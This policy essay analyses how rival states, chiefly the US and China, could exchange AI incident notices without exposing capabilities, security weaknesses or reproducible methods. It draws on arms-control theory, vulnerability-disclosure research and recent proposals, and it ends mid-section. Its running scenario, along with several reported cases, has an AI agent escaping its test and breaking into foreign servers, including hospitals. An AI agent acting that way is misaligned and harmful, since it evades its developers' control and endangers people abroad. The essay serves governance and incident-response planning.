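# Sharing AI incident information with rival states without revealing capabilities or hazards

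## The problem, and the US–China channel that now raises it

An incident notification is a message from one state to another that an AI system has caused, or may soon cause, serious harm across borders. States have exchanged similar messages about reactor accidents and falling satellites for decades. The United States and China have the most reason to want such messages about AI from each other, but they are also competing to build the systems the messages would describe. A notice detailed enough to protect the recipient may also reveal how capable the sender's systems are, how poorly the sender secures them, or how to cause the same harm again.

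### A scenario

Suppose a company in state A is testing an AI agent, meaning a model that can run programs and use the internet over many steps without a person approving each one. The agent escapes the test and starts breaking into servers in several countries. Some servers are in state B, A's main rival, and a few belong to hospitals. The company notices after a day and a half, shuts down the copies it can find and calls its government. B's responders know only that something operating from A's territory is inside their networks and moving quickly.

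Parts of this have already happened. VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, mentions the break-in by OpenAI-based agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Australian government statement that an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal. Neither victim was in a rival state.

B's responders have four questions for A, and an honest answer to any of them gives away more than B strictly needs.

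| What B asks | What B does with the answer | What else the answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems has the agent reached? | Disconnects those machines and warns their owners | Capability: the number of targets, their defences and the time taken amount to a test result for the agent. Method: if all the victims ran the same software, the list points to the flaw. |
| What traces should we look for? | Searches its own networks and blocks addresses | Method: a network address reveals little, but a full account of the agent's behaviour can serve as instructions. Security posture: the traces show what A's company records and what it misses. |
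| Has A stopped it? | Decides whether to cut connections or keep hospitals online | Security posture: how long the agent ran unseen, who noticed, and how the company shut it down. |
| Did anyone in A intend it? | Decides whether to treat the event as an accident or an attack | Capability and security posture: the best evidence of an accident is the purpose of the test, the agent's instructions and its logs. |

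The question about intent is probably the hardest to answer well. B has little reason to believe a bare denial, because A could make one just as easily if it were false.

### Three costs

The three losses in the right-hand column fall on different people and have different remedies, so it would be a mistake to group them all as "sensitive information".

Capability exposure is what a message lets the recipient infer about the power of the sender's AI systems. Suppose A writes that the agent entered forty well-defended networks in nine hours with no human help. B now has a measurement of a system that A's company may not have released or even announced. This is a loss for A because B is a rival; A would hardly mind if a small neutral country learned the same thing. B can work out a good deal from its own server logs, so the exposure is only what the notice adds to them. A can reduce it by leaving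 out the model's name, the timings and the worldwide total, and listing only the machines that are in B. Waiting would also help, because newer models soon overtake old ones, but B's responders cannot wait.

Security posture is how well a state or company guards, isolates and monitors its systems, and where it is weak. Admitting that the company took thirty-six hours to notice its own agent helps a hospital in B somewhat, but it is much more useful to an intelligence service that wants to steal the model. American officials believe that such theft is already under way. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists, among the frictions around the May summit, a memo by the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. However, a description of a weakness loses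 most of its value to a thief once the company has fixed it. The remedy is mostly to time the disclosures so that B learns at once whether the agent is still running, but learns how the company knows only after the company has fixed what went wrong.

The remaining risk is that somebody learns from the notice how to repeat the harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general idea its standard name in a 2011 paper, *Information Hazards*. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Among the kinds of hazard he distinguishes are specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, a general idea without the details, and a message that draws attention to something already public. All three can occur in the scenario. A record of the agent's steps is hazardous data. The news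 that an agent can do this at all is an idea that others may act on. A notice that names the software the agent attacked draws attention to that software, even if it contains no technical detail.

Bostrom's definition is broad enough to cover A's other two losses, since a rival who learns A's secrets may use them to do harm. People who work on biosecurity and AI often use the term more narrowly, for knowledge that would let others repeat a harm, and this narrower sense is more useful for incident notices. A and B largely share an interest in containing such knowledge, because a criminal group that learned the method could use it against either of them. B's being a rival therefore matters less than whether B can keep the information from leaking and whether A can send something that blocks the method without teaching it.

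Reducing one risk may leave another unchanged or make it worse. Sending the notice to a single trusted office in B limits the information hazard but does not reduce capability exposure, because B is the party A wants to hide its capabilities from. A precise detection rule may show a skilled reader how the agent got in, even if it reveals almost nothing about how powerful the agent is. Proof that the event was an accident may expose the company's whole monitoring system without containing any reusable method.

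If A sends nothing, hospitals in B stay exposed for longer, and B's government has to guess at the intent behind what it sees. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) draws on a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article by Christopher LaRoche, who argues that Washington and Beijing have not agreed which incidents are serious enough to report, or how each should react to a report from the other. He thinks one side could therefore misread a technical event as an attack.

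### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

Until 2026 all this was mostly a matter for think tanks. It became a practical question for the two governments over about six months.

Donald Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by a US president in nine years according to Fudan University (2026). On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. His remarks, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), covered development and governance in general and did not mention incidents.

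AI incidents became a topic in US–China talks on 20 September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng ahead of Xi's state visit to Washington. The Associated Press, in SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026), reported that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent told CNBC the next day that he wanted to move on to protocols so that the two sides could agree on the main dangers, and he named uncontrollable agents and non-state actors. The spokesman for China's commerce ministry described the talks differently in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), calling them the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

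The leaders' agreement followed within the week, in two slightly different texts. The White House released its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese State Council published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both. The American text announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

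"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the difference may be cosmetic, but it could matter in a dispute. Neither sentence defines an incident, and a government that wanted to keep quiet about an embarrassing failure might argue that an ordinary commercial model fell outside "SI". The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to the new term, but the Chinese sentences on the dialogue and the channel do not use it.

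*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the modest September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder.

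On 10 November Bessent described the plan again, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report by The Straits Times that ChinaTechNews.com reposted, quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and he said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes adds that each government would notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. In the scenario, A would therefore have to notify B, which seems right, since A's company knows most. It is unclear who should give notice if a criminal group in a third country is running a model that anybody can download.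 EconoTimes also notes that China's public summary did not include the work areas Bessent listed.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced chips. Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue, but nothing new about incident notices appears in the public record. He told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The report did not mention the incident channel, and VOA later noted that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. The Chinese account was more general. In the Xinhua wording quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In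 Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI "under human control".

As of 4 December 2026, it is unclear whether the delegations met for the November round of the dialogue, and no outcome has been confirmed. Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (24 November 2026), ran with a caption that still described the round as set for that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's udn, reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November and were preparing through the trade consultation mechanism. No other outlet seems to have given that date.

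### What the two governments have settled, and what they have not

The US and China have publicly committed to a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, but their agreement includes little else.

The trigger for using the channel is undecided, and official descriptions of it have shifted. The September proposal covered incidents that could affect national security, the leaders' texts set no threshold, and Bessent's November remarks referred to "serious" incidents. The experts VOA interviewed also differ. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expects that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would cover the scenario from its first hour. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on incidents that do grave physical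 or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally mounting a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that test, A might not have to tell B anything until a hospital had shut down. Triolo adds that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents.

Nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel. Triolo thinks it would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. So far Bessent and He, who also negotiate over tariffs, have led the dialogue, and a warning about compromised servers could easily be delayed for hours in such offices. The two militaries hold separate crisis talks, and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their crisis communication working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Neither government has explained how an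 AI notice would relate to that military channel. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident involving nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly.

The content of a notice is also undecided. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote in September that it was not clear what kinds of notifications each side would give the other, and nothing public since then has clarified this. Chan has suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details. This is a sensible start, but judging by the table above, the sensitive details are often the useful ones too.

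The published sentences on the channel also contain no rule on who in B's government may read a notice from A, whether B's intelligence service may use it, or whether B may publish it. This gap gets less attention than the missing trigger, but it may matter more. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. An official in A who expects B's intelligence analysts to read every notice will write very short ones, or find reasons why an incident falls below the threshold.

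There are five main answers to what A should send. One is to tell a rival almost nothing, because any detail may help it and A can do the most good by stopping the agent itself. Another is to publish to everyone, because defenders in every country need the facts and secrecy tends to shelter whoever made the mistake. Two others are compromises. A could send a short factual notice at once and follow it with further detail in tiers, each with its own recipients and conditions, or it could share protective measures, such as patches and detection rules, but withhold the mechanism of the attack or failure. The last is to give the full account to a neutral custodian, a third party that holds confidential information from both rivals and releases only what agreed rules allow.

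## The case for telling rivals almost nothing, and the case for publishing to everyone

The best theoretical support for telling a rival almost nothing comes from research on arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why states hardly ever agree to limit their weapons, even when doing so could save them enormous sums. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating by the other, cannot fully explain this, because a state can show that it is complying by letting the other side look. But inspectors checking that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

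### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while another monitors it. In each period a secret attempt succeeds with probability λ, and monitoring catches an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. The first state has no reason to cheat on a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the value the deal creates for both sides together, G is the cheat's gain from being newly armed rather than caught and punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left side is roughly what a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Better monitoring raises τ and therefore the left side, so no deal will hold below a minimum level of transparency.

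There is also a maximum amount of monitoring that a deal can include. More intrusive monitoring gives the monitoring state more information it could use in a war or an arms race, and past the maximum it would rather use that information than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off. If the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating is above the maximum, the two sides cannot agree on anything that requires inspections. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of it would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

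Most of the monitoring Coe and Vaynman discuss involves inspectors, spies and satellites, but they also mention voluntary reports, which "may enable unintended inferences about undisclosed information". They do not discuss accidents, but an incident notice is a report of this kind. It is safer than an inspection in one respect, because the sender can leave things out. The trade-off returns when the recipient asks for proof. Coe and Vaynman say it is most severe when other secrets are "colocated" with the thing the inspectors need to see. In the escaped-agent scenario, the logs that would show the break-ins were an accident are colocated with almost everything state A wants to hide.

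Some of those secrets are embarrassing weaknesses. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that France wanted as part of any limit on armies and air forces. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that stocks of some war material had fallen dangerously low, and that Britain could accept this only as long as other countries did not know. Besides worrying about enemies, ministers also worried that France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. A government has a similar reason to keep quiet if its leading AI company took thirty-six hours to notice what its own agent was doing.

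### The decision as an inequality

Coe and Vaynman's model describes a standing agreement. For a single notice, A's decision about whether to include a particular detail is simpler. A should include it if

(chance that the rival can help contain the harm × loss avoided) > (chance that someone exploits the detail × loss caused)

As with capability exposure, both chances should count only what the detail adds to what others already know.

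Suppose A is deciding whether to send B a full record of the agent's steps. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the record gives B a 30% chance of preventing $200 million in damage, so the expected benefit is $60 million. There is also a 10% chance that someone exploits the record and costs A $1 billion, so the expected loss is $100 million. Because the expected loss is larger than the expected benefit, A should keep the record to itself.

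| Term | Invented value | What a defender of near-silence would say | What a defender of publication would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the rival can help | 30% | Too high. A can stop the agent at its source, and B has its own logs. | Too low. Defenders in every other country can help too. |
| Loss avoided | $200 million | Most of it falls on B, and A should count only what comes back to A. | It should include later incidents that public pressure prevents. |
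| Chance of exploitation | 10% | Too low for a recipient that is already copying A's models. | Too high, because capable attackers often know already. |
| Loss caused | $1 billion | Too low. A lead in AI may be impossible to recover. | Too high, because publicity gets the weakness fixed. |

Fairly small changes in the estimates reverse the answer. If the chance of exploitation is 5% rather than 10%, the expected loss falls to $50 million and A should send the record. Nobody can estimate these chances to within a factor of two, so the inequality is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

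The first row depends on where copies of the agent are running, which A may not know. A can stop the agent alone if every copy runs on the company's own computers. But if the agent has left copies running on servers in B, only B can reach them, and A's silence helps them keep running.

Security officials and incident responders probably disagree most about the last row. An official who thinks one leak could end A's lead in AI might enter a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, which alone would outweigh any plausible saving at a hospital. But incident responders can make the same kind of argument. If there is a small chance that B mistakes the incident for an attack and retaliates, the loss avoided by telling B also becomes enormous.

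### Grounds for mistrust in 2026

Near-silence looks better the more A expects the recipient to misuse what it learns. American agencies have publicly accused Chinese companies of such misuse. On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before Washington proposed an incident channel to Beijing, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on distillation, the training of a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. They assessed that the Chinese government probably knew. CNN's *US claims Chinese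 AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes their judgment that distillation was "the critical core" of these companies' model development.

Kratsios had made a similar accusation in April, when Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already blamed Chinese firms for large distillation campaigns. China rejects these accusations. In AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), its commerce ministry calls distillation a common practice that American companies also use, and accuses the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

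The accusation's implications for incident notices are less obvious, but the advisory supports silence mainly about systems that the public cannot yet use. The agencies evidently think that a rival can benefit even from ordinary answers, since they advised American companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. By that standard, a log of an unreleased agent at work would be valuable. But distillation needs an enormous number of outputs, and one incident log is tiny next to billions of tokens. If Chinese companies can already learn this much by querying models that are on sale, a notice about one of those models would add little.

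American officials also describe the stakes differently. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the campaigns "threaten to close the gap" with American companies. On the day of the advisory, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Both men could be right, but someone who agrees with Bessent should estimate a smaller loss from one more leak.

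In *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) cites Linwei Ding's conviction in January for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google. He also thinks China may eventually turn to sabotage, for instance by breaking into AI companies' servers to delete partly trained models or by taking data centres offline. A government that takes the risk of sabotage seriously would be reluctant to tell Beijing anything about how an American company monitors its systems.

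Several recent proposals would share information about AI threats with allies and do not mention rivals as recipients. The September advisory called for information-sharing on distillation between the US government, industry and "allied nations". *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends monthly meetings with a core group of allies to share information on China's AI sector. Neither is about incident notices, and it would be unfair to say that either opposes a channel with China. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), written for the Heritage Foundation before the September summit, comes a little closer to opposing one. It urges American officials to stay sceptical that AI guardrails without enforcement or verification would do much to constrain China, and the incident channel has no published means of either. In the scenario,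 though, an allies-only rule would leave out the hospitals that need the warning, because they are in B.

Beijing has reasons for caution too. The commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. A government that sees American complaints this way might also suspect that an American question about a Chinese AI accident was really about Chinese capabilities, although Beijing's September statements do not go that far. Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviet Union refused American proposals for missile inspections in the early 1980s out of a similar suspicion, because it believed the United States would use inspections to find the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons.

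Their theory also predicts that a closed state loses more from the same amount of openness, because outsiders start out knowing less about it. This is partly why the United States tended to favour inspections during the Cold War and the USSR tended to resist them. It may also help explain why Washington proposed the AI incident channel. If the same pattern holds, Chinese notices will be shorter than American ones even when both governments act in good faith.

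### When a rival takes silence for guilt

Iraq, which Coe and Vaynman examine at length, should worry defenders of near-silence most. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Yet it obstructed inspectors for years, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and keeping Saddam alive, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without also learning how he was protected. Senior American officials concluded from the obstruction that Iraq must be hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the inspections' failure to reassure anyone contributed to the war.

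B's government could easily make the same mistake about A if all it had was a two-line message from A's foreign ministry.

A defender of near-silence can reply that Saddam's fears were well founded. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. More openness might have saved Iraq from invasion, but it might also have got Saddam killed years earlier. The defender might add that B can see for itself when the attacks stop. Coe and Vaynman's interwar cases give this some support. The great powers limited their battleships without inspections because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them.

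This second argument works only up to a point, because B's logs cannot show why the break-ins began.

The trade-off can also be milder than it first appears. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own soil. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American negotiators asked for access to a single missile factory and proposed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but judged that the arrangement would reveal enough. This is encouraging for anyone designing an incident notice, though someone who prefers silence could fairly answer that the missile negotiators needed years to reach that arrangement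 and that the AI channel has no comparable device yet.

### The case for publishing to everyone

At the other end of the range, A publishes what it knows and B reads it along with everyone else. The idea comes from a long argument in computer security about how people should handle flaws they find in somebody else's software. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, describe one camp as proposing "full and instant disclosure whether the patch is available or not". This goes further than coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately before the flaw is made public.

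Supporters of full disclosure argue that if only a product's maker knows about a flaw, customers cannot complain and the maker can put off an expensive repair. The same may be true of AI companies. Even Mahmood, whose main concern is Chinese theft, notes that security staff at these companies report pressure not to tell policymakers and other outsiders about serious weaknesses. He wants policymakers to know more but does not ask for publication. A supporter of full disclosure would say that policymakers are easier to reassure than the public, especially if they also want their country's companies to win. AI companies did publish accounts of several of their own incidents in 2026, but they chose what to include.

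Some evidence suggests that publicity speeds up repairs. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC, a centre that passes reports of flaws to software makers, and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that disclosure made makers 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Open-source makers patched faster than closed-source ones, and makers patched severe flaws sooner than mild ones.

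These effects are large, but they should be interpreted with caution. The blog Shape of Code (2016) used the same researchers' data on flaws from 2001 to 2003 to plot how long published and privately reported flaws survived before a fix. Its author thought the plot contradicted the popular belief about publicity. A raw comparison like this can mislead, because people may publish different kinds of flaw from those they report privately, and Arora and colleagues found that severity affects how quickly makers respond. Still, the effect of publicity is evidently not obvious from the raw data. The data are also more than twenty years old, so I would not expect the figure of 29 days to hold for software makers today.

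The researchers also found that makers responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. They think this might reflect CERT/CC's better communication with makers and the value of its analysis. A competent intermediary may therefore account for some of the faster response that supporters of full disclosure credit to publicity.

The other main argument for publishing is that secrecy mainly keeps information from defenders. Skilled attackers look for flaws full time and may already have found this one, whereas a hospital's administrator learns of it only when somebody announces it. In terms of the inequality, publication then adds little to the chance of exploitation and a good deal to the chance of containing the harm.

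The evidence on this is mixed. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws made public through full disclosure with attacks on flaws reported through a more limited process. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target systems, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. So many attackers did not already know about the flaws, or at least had not acted on what they knew. A summary on a Temple University course site, apparently of the same study, adds a result that favors publishing: full disclosure did not change the total volume of attacks. The attacks came earlier, but the flaws also stopped being useful to attackers sooner.

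That trade might be acceptable for ordinary software, where an administrator who reads the announcement can install a patch or switch something off, but it is harder to accept in the scenario. The agent entered forty networks in nine hours, so even if the maker responded 29 days sooner, it would be far too late for any of them. If the notice described how the agent got in, other attackers could start using the method that afternoon. The owners of the affected software can fix the particular flaws the agent used, but no patch removes its general skill at breaking into systems. The patch studies therefore support publishing as a way to make the company improve once it and the victims have contained the incident, but they give little support to publishing everything in the first hours.

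Supporters of publication can also argue that a public notice favours no single state. This has diplomatic value, since A's allies cannot complain that A told its rival first, and small countries that nobody would have thought to call also get the warning. But publishing does not limit what B learns about A's capabilities, because B reads the notice too. States also won't benefit equally, since one with its own frontier AI companies and a large intelligence service will get far more out of a technical account than one with neither.

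A norm of publication would also be even-handed only if both rivals followed it. CNAS wants the US Commerce Department to publish security assessments of advanced Chinese AI systems within 72 hours of their release. It thinks American developers have already received too much of the critical attention, and its six recommendations include nothing comparable for American systems. If Beijing adopted the same policy toward American systems, each country would have excellent public information about the other's failures but very little about its own.

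## The case for short factual notices released in tiers

Tiered disclosure lets A decide separately who should receive each detail and when, whereas near-silence and full publication treat the incident as a single package. In the first hour, the addresses of the hospital servers that the agent has entered are very useful to B, and they reveal little about the agent. The agent's full log reveals far more and is less useful to a hospital, and A can decide about it next month.

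The forum post *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* sorts readers into tiers. The public learns whether the company has paused access, who is investigating and when to expect the next update. Independent evaluators and officials may need much more detail. Details that could help someone repeat the attack go only to people who need them for their work and can keep them secure. The post also suggests that anyone who withholds information should name the specific risk and accept a later review, and that the two sides should use a technical channel before either makes a public accusation.

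A's security officials can approve a short factual notice quickly because it contains little they would object to. A fixed template would also make B less likely to treat silence as a sign of guilt, as American officials did with Iraq. For example, if both governments have agreed that first notices never name the model, B can't infer anything from the missing name.

### The IAPS proposals

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has published several proposals for applying this to the United States and China. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh), published soon after the May summit, provisionally recommends a voluntary channel between civilian agencies. The channel would carry technical facts about incidents, impose no enforceable commitments, and exclude attribution, intelligence exchange and wider disputes about AI governance.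 Attribution here presumably means accusations, since a notice about A's own agent has to identify whose agent it is.

They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The escaped agent probably qualifies once it reaches a hospital. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm but did not, so it would also cover an agent that the company caught just in time.

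Elmgren and Koh think the existing hotlines are too slow and too political. The Defense Telephone Link between the US and Chinese militaries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, longer than the agent in the scenario ran before anyone noticed it. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Elmgren and Koh therefore want a channel that has civilian hosts and is used regularly outside emergencies. One option they describe pairs the US State Department and CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, with China's foreign ministry and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

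They also worry that Beijing might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms. They think the best protection is for both governments to see roughly equal risk, so that each wants the channel for its own sake. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise recommends regular exchanges between technical experts rather than a negotiation in which each side gives something up.

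Their three tiers govern when the two governments use the channel and how it works. The tiers draw on the work of the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for leading AI companies, which distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and depends on relationships, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated authority, and from incident response. These tiers are useful, but they mostly cover how urgent a message is and what the recipient should do with it. Because A would still have to decide how much of the agent's log to include, it also needs tiers of content.

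A later and broader IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommends a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. It would have military and civilian subgroups and include industry representatives. Godek and Elmgren borrow the format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the U.S. and Chinese militaries have discussed safety at sea since 1998.

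A standing body could settle questions that a short notice cannot, such as when B is entitled to a fuller account, but it also gives either government more to cancel. Elmgren and Koh warn that military institutions are especially exposed to political shocks. For example, Beijing cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, though they later resumed. It would be safer to run the notices alongside the dialogue rather than as part of it, so that cancelling the meetings does not stop the notices.

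After the September agreement, IAPS published a memo, *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification*, which recommends a standard text template for serious incidents. But in mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the mechanism was not yet operational and that senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly.

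### Deciding when to send a notice

A template is of little use unless people know when to fill it in. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that sorts incidents into three groups. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means other countries should get information or support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

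An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Did an AI system help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as they often do for military systems?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did the developer lose control? Any of these leads straight to "escalate", even if nobody has come to harm.
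4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them as a cluster.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require other countries?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The scenario meets the third criterion for escalation because the company has lost control of its agent, so A would send a notice before any hospital shut down. The model for this rule is the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that governments must report even if they have only one case.

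Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten incidents. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". They describe the test's weaknesses but don't count its wrong answers. The test worked well for sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear. It had more trouble with harms that build up from many small cases, such as psychological harm among chatbot users and the sexualised deepfakes that users made with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. Both came out as "escalate" only after the assessors had grouped the cases. Even that result looks shaky, because the paper also reports that neither incident reached level 4 in any single category of harm when the assessors applied the scale's numerical descriptions.

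Near misses are also hard to classify. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. The incident had done little damage by then, although an attacker could have done a great deal, and it was classified as an "alert".

The bigger problem for the US and China is that none of the five incidents that escalated clearly belongs in the IAPS channel. Three were operations that investigators had linked to states, one to China and two to Russia, and Elmgren and Koh would handle those elsewhere. The other two, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, fit the IAPS definition poorly because neither had a single event behind it. The third criterion seems right for an agent that escapes a test and breaks into computers abroad, but these trials are weak evidence for it because none of the ten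 incidents was of that kind. The two governments should also be cautious about excluding military systems, because a rival is especially likely to misread a military accident.

Gomez and colleagues leave out intent because assessors can rarely establish it in the first hours of an incident. This fits the IAPS rule against attribution, but B's leaders want to know about intent most.

### Categories instead of a story

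If A lets an engineer describe the incident freely, she will probably reveal more than she means to. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what reports on compromised AI agents should contain. It suggests that standard reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough that each covers many reports. In its notice about the escaped agent, A might write "up to three days" instead of "thirty-six hours", and "more than ten networks" instead of "forty networks in nine hours".

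The level of detail in incident categories is a trade-off. If the categories are too fine, an unusual combination identifies whoever sent the report, and if they are too coarse, they hide differences that matter. For example, "unauthorised access by an AI agent" would cover both a nuisance and an emergency.

The loss is greater when an incident involves an agent. Pustozerova and colleagues stress that an agent's incident unfolds over many steps, and that harm can come from interactions between components even when each one works as its makers expected. Ticked boxes can't convey that sequence. B's responders would learn that the agent had entered a hospital but not what it tended to do next, which they would need to know to act before it does.

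Coarse categories also protect a sender less between two states than in a large database, where many senders fit the same description. If A sends two notices a year and only four of its companies could have built the agent, B will often guess the company correctly. The categories still hide the exact figures, which probably reveal more about A's capabilities than the company's name does.

Pustozerova and colleagues also separate the evidence a company records from the part it discloses. Tiered disclosure depends on this separation, because A can release a log later only if its company has kept it. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short for a compromise that an attacker builds up gradually.

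### Labels that bind only the willing

Computer security teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, to mark who may read a message. The sender attaches one of four labels. RED restricts the message to the individuals who receive it. AMBER allows them to share it with people in their own organisation and its clients who need to know, and a variant, AMBER+STRICT, excludes the clients. GREEN allows sharing within the wider security community but not in public, and CLEAR sets no limit.

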